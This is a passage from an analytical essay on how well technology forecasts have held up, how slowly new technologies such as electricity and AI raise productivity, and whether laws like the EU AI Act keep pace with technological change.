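Brain implants are late by a similar margin. Kurzweil predicted that something close to a cure for paraplegia would exist around 2010. In 2019 Musk hoped that Neuralink would operate on its first patient by the end of 2020, but it did so in January 2024. The company reportedly told investors in 2025 that it expected to perform 2,000 operations a year by 2029 and 20,000 a year by 2031. It added only about ten people to its trials between January and November 2026. To reach 2,000 a year by 2029, it would have to double its yearly operations about every five months.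 Approval for sale could bring a sudden jump, but Neuralink's pivotal trial has just begun.

### Predictions that were too cautious

Forecasters have also underestimated the speed of change. Some climate models projected that the price of solar power would fall more slowly than it did. Kurzweil's prediction that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998 was slightly too cautious, since it happened in 1997. The largest recent errors concern AI.

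In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI's score on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model then solved about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 50% in 2025. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%, so AI reached that level three years earlier than they expected.

The following year, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that it would happen by 2025, and their median date was 2035. The AI specialists gave an 8.6% chance, and their median date was 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and AI systems have since been applied to open research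 questions.

Coding forecasts went out of date even faster. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted that the best AI's 50% time horizon on software tasks would reach a median of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of it falling between 15 and 40. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) explains her reasoning. The best model's time horizon was then about five hours, and the trend since 2019 was slightly less than two doublings a year, which gave a little under 20 hours. She raised that to 24 in case the recent, faster trend continued.

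In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take people 12 hours about half the time, and Cotra raised her forecast from 24 hours to more than 100. The model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once. Neither forecast can be checked exactly, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. But if task length doubles every 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate, it will grow from 12 hours to about 80 in ten months. This calculation mixes two sets of tasks, but it still leaves little doubt that the 24-hour forecast was too low.

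Frey and Osborne made a subtler error of the same kind by expecting creative and social skills to protect jobs from automation. Broady and colleagues point out that AI is now most useful in writing, programming, sales and customer service, fields that include many occupations Frey and Osborne scored as fairly safe in 2013.

A forecast for the end of 2026 can be proved too cautious in February, but it can't be proved too bold until the year is over. The AI forecasts already known to be wrong at any given time will therefore include too many cautious ones. This bias doesn't explain the errors in the mathematics forecasts, which had reached or nearly reached their dates. An event with an 8.6% chance also happens sometimes, so a single surprise proves little, but these errors were all in the same direction.

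### Capability, dates and consequences

*Futurism's Track Record* argues that futurists are fairly good at predicting what will become technically possible, too optimistic about how soon, and poor at predicting social consequences or which products will sell. One reader gives airships as an example. Inventors correctly predicted that airships would fly, but nearly everyone misjudged what people would use them for.

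This is an impression from reading history, but Arb's grades allow a rough test. Karnofsky gives separate figures for predictions about what technology could do. Subtracting them from the totals leaves those about how technology would affect the economy or culture:

| | Capability predictions right | Economic and cultural predictions right |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
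| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three writers did better on capability, though the gap is modest for Clarke, who made most of the predictions. The table leaves out ambiguous results and near misses, and counting those as wrong lowers the totals to 42% and 31%. Arb filled in most of the dates itself, so its data can't show how well the three predicted timing.

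Timing is easier to study in Kurzweil's case, because volunteers could grade his 2019 predictions again in 2029 and 2039. If most have come true by then, he was right about what the technology could do but expected it too early. Some may come true for reasons unrelated to technical progress. He expected most lessons and meetings to be remote by 2019, and a few months after that deadline the pandemic moved most of them online in many places, using software that people had owned for years but mostly chosen not to use.

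Whether predictions have been too early or too late depends on the field and the forecaster. Forecasters have usually been too early on vehicles, rockets, medicine and anything else that has to work safely in the physical world. They have done better on computing, and since 2021 they have been too late on AI tasks that a program can check. Futurists such as Kurzweil and Toffler expect progress to speed up. According to Luu, Toffler often picked out trends just before they ended, including the rising speed of travel. Superforecasters start from how often similar things happened in the past, so they are slow to recognize a real acceleration.

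Social forecasts have the worst record, and the claim that society can't adapt depends on them. We could forecast AI's time horizon accurately and still not know how many people would lose their jobs, as the cases of forklift drivers and translators showed.

### Forecasts nobody can grade yet

Forecasts of when AI will outperform people now differ widely. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). The update predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

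*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives forecasts of when AI will beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

The panel's standard, the 90th percentile, is lower than that of the best experts in the world, which should make the panel's date earlier. But the panel's standard must be met in "every occupation", so one profession that is hard to automate can delay the date by decades. The AI Futures Project's first milestone concerns a single occupation, in which AI is unusually strong. Its second milestone is much closer to the panel's, because AI that outdid top experts at virtually every task would meet the panel's standard in nearly every occupation. Differences in wording therefore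 can't account for the whole gap of 20 years or more.

Timing may explain part of the rest. The institute polled its panel in April and May, before the AI Futures Project had its main evidence, an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. The institute's earlier superforecasters were also far too cautious about mathematics. But Naam found that *AI 2027* overstated what AI can do in real research work more than 100-fold.

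By the end of 2027, it will be clear whether AI has replaced the best AI researchers. A 35–65% chance is harder to grade because it is consistent with either outcome. The panel's dates could turn out to be too late in any year from now on, but nobody can show that they were too early until about 2050.

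## How long does a new technology take to change the economy?

Forecasts of social effects often fail because of two delays that economists have measured. A technology can work for decades before most people use it, and people can use it for years before it raises output.

### Two centuries of adoption lags

Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated how long 15 technologies, including railways, electricity and the internet, took to reach 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. Their "adoption lag" runs from a technology's invention to its first use in a given country, so it leaves out the later changes in law and habit that count towards an adaptation lag. The average adoption lag was 47 years (45 in the version published in 2010), and the median was 35.

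Researchers infer when a technology reached a country from how its use grew afterwards. Use tends to rise steeply just after a technology arrives and more gently later, so a country where use is still rising steeply in a given year probably started late. Steam and motor ships date from an American patent of 1788. Their estimated arrival dates are 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The method gave plausible and precise dates in about two-thirds of cases.

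Newer technologies reach countries sooner after they are invented. The lag shortens by an average of 4.3 years for each decade later a technology was invented. This trend is almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before the internet. It can't continue forever, because at that rate a 47-year lag would reach zero in about 110 years.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and got an average of 41 years:

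| Technology | Dated from | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 117 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

The table probably exaggerates the speed-up. Fink and colleagues date solar power from a laboratory cell and electric cars from a General Motors prototype, but 4G from its commercial launch in Norway. The data also end in 2023, so a technology launched in 2009 can't have a measured lag of more than 14 years. But these problems don't explain why lags were already falling among nineteenth-century inventions. Solar power and electric cars also suggest that recent technologies don't always spread quickly. Robots, which need factories and supply chains,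 may spread more like them than like 4G.

When a technology reaches a country is also different from how much the country then uses it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) separates the two by comparing each country's usage curve with a common one. Late arrival moves the curve to the right, and light use moves it down. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the average technology 53% as intensively as advanced ones, or 44% in one of their regressions. The internet reached countries within six years on average, yet developing economies use it less than half as intensively as advanced ones. Developing economies score higher on 4G, but that figure counts people within reach of a network, whether or not they own a phone.

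### One big motor

Around 1900, nearly two decades after Edison's first power stations, electric motors supplied about 5% of the power for American factory machinery. The economic historian Paul David (1990) found that they took roughly another two decades to reach 50%. The productivity gains came even later, and factory layout explains much of the delay.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine turned iron or steel shafts hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were running. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if another order would have suited the work better.

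The first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with a motor and changed nothing else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts and belts. This let the mill use water power from a site upriver, but it didn't reduce friction or breakdowns, or let the mill rearrange its machines. Switching to electricity didn't always save money on power either. In 1891 large plants could still run their machinery more cheaply on steam, because big steam engines were fairly efficient and electricity was expensive in large amounts.

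Factories next divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. Then came "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. Steam could not power machines individually because small steam engines were far too inefficient, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* Without heavy shafts overhead, owners could build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange machines in the order of the work. They could also alter one department without shutting down the others.

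David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, show how late the benefit came. In American manufacturing, total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Output per unit of capital had halved between 1879 and 1919, according to Devine's figures, and then rose by half over the next ten years.

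Owners had good reason to wait, because scrapping a working steam-age factory for a better layout would have lost money. Power from utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914–17. David and Wright also point to rising labour costs, which had little to do with electricity. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and hourly industrial wages rose 50–70% relative to prices in a decade, so employers had more reason to save labour. The 1920s were also a good time to finance new plants. The 40 years between the first factory motor, in 1883, and the boom therefore reflect these economic conditions as well as the time reorganisation takes. If power had been cheaper or labour more expensive in 1900, reorganisation might have happened much sooner.

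### Why productivity can fall first

Official statistics may also miss part of the benefit while firms are reorganising. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) note in *The Productivity J-Curve* that firms adopting a broadly useful technology also have to invest in assets such as new procedures, training and software, which national accounts measure poorly.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign how it works, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity drops by 10%, although those ten people have produced something valuable. The next year they return to their old jobs, and the redesigned firm makes 110 units. Measured productivity jumps by 22%. That overstates the improvement, partly because 90 was an artificially low base and partly because the statistics don't count the new procedures as capital the firm had to pay for. Plotted over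 time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their model to the United States. After adjusting for hidden investment linked to computer hardware and software, they found that total factor productivity was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. The official figures missed a large amount of output, though the gap built up over many years.

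AI enthusiasts can easily misuse the J-curve to explain away disappointing productivity figures, because productivity can be flat whether a technology is useless or is useful but still in its investment phase. Telling the two apart requires an estimate of the hidden investment that doesn't depend on the hoped-for gains.

### "AI as normal technology"

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied the history of electrification to AI, in an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute as *AI as Normal Technology*. "Normal" does not mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. Their claim is that AI's large economic effects will take decades, because better methods change little until someone builds products from them, people use the products and organisations adjust. Each stage has its own pace and its own obstacles,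 which Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides, lays out roughly as follows:

| Stage | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | Studies of how much a tool helps its users | Unreliability and the final steps to a usable product |
| Early adoption | Surveys | Learning time and safety |
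| Adaptation | Economic statistics | Organisational change, laws and norms |

Safety matters most where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about people, such as assessing the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They also cite a sepsis-detection tool from the health-software company Epic that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

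Outside such fields, the limit is how quickly people and organisations change their ways of working. Narayanan and Kapoor think slow adoption also holds back AI itself. Narayanan argues that AI has already learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn from use, as self-driving cars did over many years. This is the weakest part of the case, because AI has since improved fastest at code and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers can train models without customers. Slow adoption may therefore delay AI's effects without slowing its capabilities much, which would widen the gap between the two.

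### How many people and firms use AI

Estimates of AI adoption in the United States range from 18% to 78%, depending on what surveys count. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) compares three surveys for the Federal Reserve. The Census Bureau found that about 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025. A household survey found that 41% of the workforce used generative AI at work. A survey of executives found that 78% of the workforce worked for employers that had adopted some form of AI.

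Allen thinks much of the difference comes from firm size. Most American firms are tiny, large firms use AI more, and a worker picked at random probably has a large employer. Newer Census data suggest that size explains less. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which covers November 2025 to January 2026, also finds that 18% of firms use AI, but the figure rises only to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Weighting therefore accounts for about a quarter of the gap between 18% and 78%. The rest must come from other differences, such as who answers and what they take "using AI" to mean. For instance, the Census Bureau asks about the past two weeks, and Allen notes that executives may feel pressure to say yes.

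Estimates of how many firms use AI depend on how the survey question is worded. The Census Bureau used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services". Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, reports that use by that definition rose from 4.6% of firms in early 2024 to about 10% in September 2025. That is a doubling roughly every 18 months. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about "any business function", and the share jumped to about 18% within weeks. It then stayed between 17% and 20% until May 2026, while 20–23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

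Individuals report using AI at higher rates than firms do. Gallup found in February 2026 that half of employees used AI at work, up from 21% in mid-2023, but only 13% used it daily, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55% of workers have at some point used AI for at least one of 11 tasks at work.

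Depth of use is much lower, and it has grown far more slowly than AI's capabilities. The FRED Blog, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, has figures for generative AI over seven quarters:

| Measure | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% | 21% |
| Work hours in which it helped | 4.1% | 6.3% | 28% |
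| Work hours it saved | 1.6% | 2.2% | 20% |

Over the same 21 months, AI's 50% time horizon grew about 30-fold if it doubled every 131 days, METR's estimate for models since 2023, while hours saved grew 1.4-fold. The saving per assisted hour fell slightly, from 39% to 35%. Newer users who were less skilled or had less suitable work may have offset the gains from better models, and the survey may miss work done by unattended agents. The savings are also workers' own unchecked estimates, but the two surveys of time saved roughly agree. The FRED figures imply that a weekly user with a 40-hour week saves a little over two hours, and in the Census survey the most common answer among those who had used AI in the past week was one to two hours.

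Most of this use is ordinary office work. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* lists writing, analysing documents and searching for information as the leading tasks for generative AI. Firms that have adopted AI use it most often in sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). In a Census Bureau survey of workers reported by CBS News, 12% use AI for customer support and fewer use it to write code, the field where AI is strongest. AI can therefore get much better at coding without changing most people's working week very much.

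Evidence that safety concerns limit AI adoption is mixed across industries. Health care lags behind finance and professional services, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But finance is also heavily regulated, and 63% of its workers used generative AI in late 2025, more than in any other industry Allen compares. This may not contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, because their argument is about risky decisions, and a bank employee can use AI to summarise a report without letting it approve a loan. Surveys that asked which decisions AI makes would test their claim better than surveys of who uses it.

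### What the productivity figures show

American output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026), compared with 4.9% a year earlier (The Business Times, *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised*, 2026). Single quarters are too erratic to show a trend. Over four quarters, growth was 1.9% to the third quarter of 2025 and 2.1% to the third quarter of 2026, so it has barely accelerated.

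The improvement is clearer over a longer period. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. The extra 0.7 percentage points a year have made output per hour about 4.7% higher than it would have been at the earlier rate.

Time saved by AI could account for less than half of that. If AI saves 2.2% of work hours and workers spend every saved hour on equally productive work, output per hour rises by about 2.2%. In practice, some of the time goes into longer breaks or less useful tasks. The period of faster growth also includes nearly three years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But AI can also raise output without saving anyone time, by improving the quality of work or doing jobs that nobody would otherwise have done.

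Comparing industries suggests a somewhat larger role for AI. In late 2025, Mint's *Behind job weakness are hints of a productivity revival* reported that Goldman Sachs had found the improvement in productivity concentrated in technology and related fields such as research, engineering and consulting. These fields have some of the best uses for AI, but Goldman thought it was too early to attribute all of the acceleration to it. Spending on AI also raises output in the industries that supply it, even if the buyers never become more productive.

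A J-curve could be hiding further gains. If firms spent 1% of their working time reorganising around AI, measured output per hour would be about 1% too low, which is nearly half the estimated time saving. No one has published the actual share of time for 2026, so the size of the hidden gains is a guess. No dip is visible in the national data, but a 1% dip would be easy to miss.

### Why AI could spread faster than electricity

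The strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI avoids several of the obstacles that delayed electric power. People can use it on phones and computers they already own, without replacing a building. According to Devine, 250 of the electric motors developed by Frank Sprague were running in American cities in late 1886, four years after Edison began selling power. Four years after ChatGPT's release, about half of American employees use AI at work. Employees can also start without waiting for their employer. In the 2026 Census data, workers use AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, more than the 18% of firms that use it in a business function.

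These figures are good evidence that AI has a short adoption lag, but weaker evidence about depth of use, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect the delay. They cited a 2024 survey in which generative AI assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. The FRED series starts at 4.1% and has since reached 6.3%. At its recent growth rate of 28% a year, the share would take more than eight years to reach half of all work hours.

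AI might also speed up the reorganisation itself because, unlike a motor, it can draft new procedures, move records between old computer systems and rewrite software. The best evidence comes from AI developers. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled, mostly because the company uses its own models. But few employers resemble Anthropic, whose work is almost entirely digital and whose staff know the tools unusually well.

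Most firms have so far fitted AI into existing jobs. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 66% of users rely on AI only to help people with their tasks, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions, and 2% of firms have cut jobs because of it. This resembles the stage of electrification when factories attached electric motors to their old drive shafts. Firms that use AI more widely also perform better commercially, as we would expect if deeper reorganisation improves results. But successful firms can also afford more experiments, so their success could be what leads them to use AI more widely.

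The remaining possibility is that new firms will build themselves around AI and take customers from slower rivals, much as new factories allowed electricity to change manufacturing in the 1920s. There are early signs of this in research cited by Allen, which shows that younger firms are active users of AI and that the number of new AI-related businesses jumped in 2023.

New firms would need years to change the whole economy this way, because they start small. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workers. Large firms are also ahead in adopting AI. In August 2026, more than a third of the largest used it, compared with about a fifth of the smallest, according to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*. If small AI-based firms did start to win large markets, their share of sales would show it sooner than employment figures, because such firms could sell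 a great deal with very few staff.

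## Can laws and public institutions keep up?

Many legal scholars think legislatures and regulators are falling further behind as technology speeds up. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) call this the pacing problem in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. A company that is slow to adopt a new technology risks losing customers to a faster rival, but legislatures and regulators face no such competition.

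In his chapter of that book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), the law professor Gary Marchant argues that lawmakers write rules as if technology and science would stand still, and that legal institutions are, "if anything, slowing down". His example of a static rule is the US Clean Air Act. In 1990 Congress tied a schedule of penalties to the ozone limit then in force, although the same law required regulators to review that limit every five years. When they changed the limit in 1997, the schedule no longer matched it.

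The British academic David Collingridge described a different difficulty in 1980. *Social Control of Technological Risks* summarises the Collingridge dilemma this way: regulators can't manage a technology's risks early because they know too little, and can't manage them later because they have too little control. By the time the harm is clear, firms have invested in the technology and people have organised their lives around it. Morozov (2012), in *The Collingridge Dilemma*, describes this as a trade-off between knowing a technology's effects and being able to influence its course.

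If slow procedure is the problem, faster procedure should help, but if Collingridge is right, a faster legislature would also be acting on less information.

### Is the lag growing?

Showing that laws arrive later than they used to requires lags measured the same way in different periods. There is surprisingly little evidence of that kind, though examples of late laws are easy to find.

Most of the evidence concerns American regulators. The "ossification" thesis holds that from the mid-1970s courts, presidents and Congress added so many checks on agencies that writing a rule became slow and expensive. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) examined 2,718 final rules that the Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990. The department issued over 50% more rules a year in 1976–90 than in 1955–75, although the thesis implies that output should have fallen. Yackee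 and Yackee judged the evidence for ossification mixed and relatively weak.

Counting rules is a crude test, because a rule protecting one species counts as much as a national safety standard. The Fish and Wildlife Service's rule output rose by more than 170%, and by the late 1980s most of its rules concerned endangered species. Final rules from the Bureau of Indian Affairs fell by 36%. But according to The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012), an earlier study by Yackee and Yackee that measured time instead of volume also cast doubt on a general slowdown. That study covered all non-routine rules from every federal agency over nearly two decades.

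The time it takes to make a rule varies widely between agencies. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* puts the median at 13 months, but the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplace safety, finished only four rules in the period studied and took an average of ten years on each. The agency expects strong resistance from industry and proceeds very carefully.

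These figures also count only the time after a rule is proposed. *Handmaidens of the legislature* matched 348 laws giving the Interior Department new powers with the draft rules that followed, and The Regulatory Review reports that the wait between law and draft ranged from a few months to many decades.

The evidence that lawmaking has slowed looks stronger for Congress. An essay excerpted by Reason (2025) argues that Congress no longer regularly revisits its most important statutes, as it once did, which leaves obsolete laws in place. Counts of new rules are less useful evidence. *The 2026 Unconstitutionality Index* (2026), from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, reports 2,441 federal rules for 2025, a record low. But the US government was trying to cut regulation that year, so the low count probably reflects that policy.

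This evidence supports the claim that law is often late much better than the claim that the delay is growing, because none of it compares the lag behind one technology with the lag behind a later one.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission started early, proposing the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT's release. The proposal sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses and set strict duties for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers. General-purpose chatbots didn't fit these categories well, so lawmakers had to add a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations.

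| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the law |
| December 2023 | Parliament and member states agree on the main terms |
| August 2024 | The law enters into force |
| February 2025 | First bans apply, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work |
| August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models apply |
| November 2025 | Commission proposes postponing the high-risk rules |
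| 27 July 2026 | The postponement takes effect |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties apply, and the Commission can fine makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent applies |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to stand-alone systems (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI built into products (originally August 2027) |

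The current dates are from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the postponement came only days before the deadline it replaced.

The high-risk rules for stand-alone systems will therefore apply six years and seven months after the proposal. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, AI's time horizon would grow about 22-fold during the 16-month postponement alone. That growth matters little for a rule about checking hiring software for bias, but it matters more for general-purpose models, where the EU acted faster. Makers of these models had to start documenting them and publishing a summary of their training data 32 months after ChatGPT's release, though the Commission could not fine them until a year later.

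The official reason for the postponement is that technical standards were late and some countries had not set up their authorities. The standards matter because a company that follows them is legally presumed to comply, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. The IT lawyer Joerg Heidrich gave a similar explanation in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, calling the original date practically impossible to meet. But TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* mentions reports of lobbying by large American and European technology companies. Both may have contributed, but the public record doesn't show how much.

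Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the high-risk duties excessive and argues that the EU postponed them without fixing them. The postponement also gives companies 16 more months to put high-risk systems on the market before the rules start to apply. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design, so some will stay outside the rules well beyond 2027.

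### Robots

On the same day in April 2021, the Commission proposed replacing its 2006 Machinery Directive, the main EU safety law for robots. The new Machinery Regulation covers safety components that learn. If a robot arm relies on a trained model to detect people and stop in time, the maker will need an independent body to assess that component instead of certifying it itself.

Parliament and the member states took 26 months to adopt the regulation, finishing in June 2023. Manufacturers and standards bodies asked for time to prepare, so it applies from 20 January 2027, 43 months after adoption. The delay for the AI Act's high-risk rules is split more evenly, with 39 months before the law entered into force and 40 after.

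European robots were still regulated in the meantime. The 2006 directive requires the maker of any machine to assess and reduce its hazards, whether an engineer wrote its movements or a neural network learned them. But the old law lacked a specific procedure for a safety component whose behaviour can change with training.

### Neural data

How far the law lags behind neurotechnology depends almost entirely on when you start counting. Consumers could buy headsets that record the brain's electrical activity through the scalp by 2009. Colorado became the first US state to protect "neural data" by name in 2024, about 15 years later. But few people owned such headsets, and Colorado's bill took effect only seven months after it was introduced. Legislators were adding a definition to an existing privacy law, which is much quicker than writing a new one.

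California's law took effect in January 2025, Montana's in October 2025 and Connecticut's in July 2026. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025, two years after its members asked for one. The recommendation covers far more than privacy, including mental autonomy and children's use of neurotechnology, but it isn't legally binding.

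The state laws differ in what they protect. Colorado's covers neural data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone, so a company that infers a customer's mood may fall outside it. Connecticut's covers data from the brain and spinal cord but not from the nerves in the limbs, which leaves out wristbands that read signals at the wrist. California's covers both. These small differences in wording have large consequences, and they show how hard it is to define a product category while companies are still inventing it.

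The United States has regulated brain implants as medical devices since 1976, which is why Neuralink needed permission for its trials. The new laws mostly cover consumer products that the earlier rules did not.

### Satellites and debris

Spaceflight is unusual because companies need a licence before they launch. SpaceX applied to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in November 2016 for permission to operate 4,425 Starlink satellites. It got the licence in March 2018, 14 months before it launched the first large batch in May 2019.

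The rules on debris have kept up less well. A dead satellite can stay in orbit for decades or centuries, and a collision can break it into thousands of pieces, each of which can destroy another satellite. Since the mid-1990s the usual guideline has been to remove a satellite from low orbit within 25 years of the end of its mission. The FCC opened a review of its debris rules in November 2018, when about 2,000 satellites were working. It cut the limit to five years in September 2022, when roughly 6,000 were working. The new limit took effect for satellites launched from late September 2024, when there were about 10,000.

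The number of satellites had grown fivefold during the review, doubling about every two and a half years. Yet the five-year rule requires little of SpaceX, the company responsible for most of that growth, because its Starlink satellites fly low enough that atmospheric drag brings them down within about five years even if they fail. The rule matters more for operators in higher orbits, and it does nothing about debris already in orbit. It also applies only to satellites that the FCC licenses or allows to serve the American market.

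Measured from the first formal step, the timelines for the four fields look like this:

| Rule | First formal step | Starts to apply | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for stand-alone high-risk AI | April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| EU Machinery Regulation | April 2021 | January 2027 | 5 years 9 months |
| Colorado's neural data law | January 2024 | August 2024 | 7 months |
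| UNESCO recommendation (not binding) | November 2023 | November 2025 | 2 years |
| US five-year limit for dead satellites | November 2018 | September 2024 | 5 years 10 months |

Major binding rules took about six years here, far less than the half-century Ogburn counted for workers' compensation. But he started counting decades before anyone drafted a law, so the comparison can't show that lawmakers have become faster.

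### Is slowness really the problem?

Old, general laws often cover new technology. Laws against employment discrimination still apply when an employer discriminates by using AI. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty made governments responsible for their companies' activities in space half a century before Starlink. Counting every year without a technology-specific law as a lag would badly overstate how far the law is behind.

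General laws can still fail in practice. The European Commission's *AI Act* argues that existing legislation gives some protection but not enough, because people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision. A rejected applicant might have a good discrimination case but no way to prove it. Because the right already exists, this gap is much narrower than having no law at all, and the new law mainly adds requirements for records and disclosure.

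Acting earlier has drawbacks too. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes one writer's call to regulate technologies such as AI "early and often", and objects to regulating in advance. American food law supports that objection. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals, when scientists thought such substances were rare. They later found that about half of the chemicals they tested caused cancer in animals at very high doses. Courts wouldn't let regulators exempt trivial risks, and Congress didn't exempt pesticide residues until 1996.

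In this example, Congress acted on the best science of its day and still got the threshold wrong, which illustrates Collingridge's point about early knowledge. The mistake did so much damage because Congress took 38 years to correct it, which illustrates Marchant's point. An early rule is much less risky if lawmakers can revise it easily.

Delay may also reflect disagreement. The EU took 39 months to turn the proposed AI Act into law but only eight to pass the postponement, using the same institutions and much the same procedure. The later law was shorter and faced a deadline, but lawmakers also agreed more readily on delaying duties than on imposing them. Disagreement also helps explain why the workplace safety agency's rules take ten years to make, since much of that time goes into preparing for opposition from industry.

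If disagreement is the main cause of delay, faster procedures would help only a little, because the losing side would keep fighting in court or lobby for a postponement. The AI Act's history fits this fairly well. Still, people harmed in the meantime wait just as long whether the cause is conflict or bureaucracy.

### What made some responses fast

**The year 2000 computer repair** had a deadline that nobody could postpone. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Programmers had known this for decades and mostly left it alone, because the programs still worked and fixing them cost money. Serious work began only in the second half of the 1990s. Companies and governments then spent roughly $300 billion or more worldwide, and there were only scattered failures when the new year arrived.

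The fix was tedious but well understood, and each organisation had a strong interest in repairing its own systems. In 1998 the US Congress also limited the legal risk of sharing information about the problem. Sceptics note that some countries spent little and still had few failures. Those countries depended less on old software and could use repairs that others had paid for, so their experience doesn't show that the work was unnecessary, but some of the money was probably wasted.

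The Montreal Protocol is the best example of law catching up with an entrenched technology. Manufacturers had sold chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in fridges and spray cans, since the 1930s. Two chemists warned in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985, and governments signed the protocol 28 months later. Rich countries had ended nearly all CFC production by 1996.

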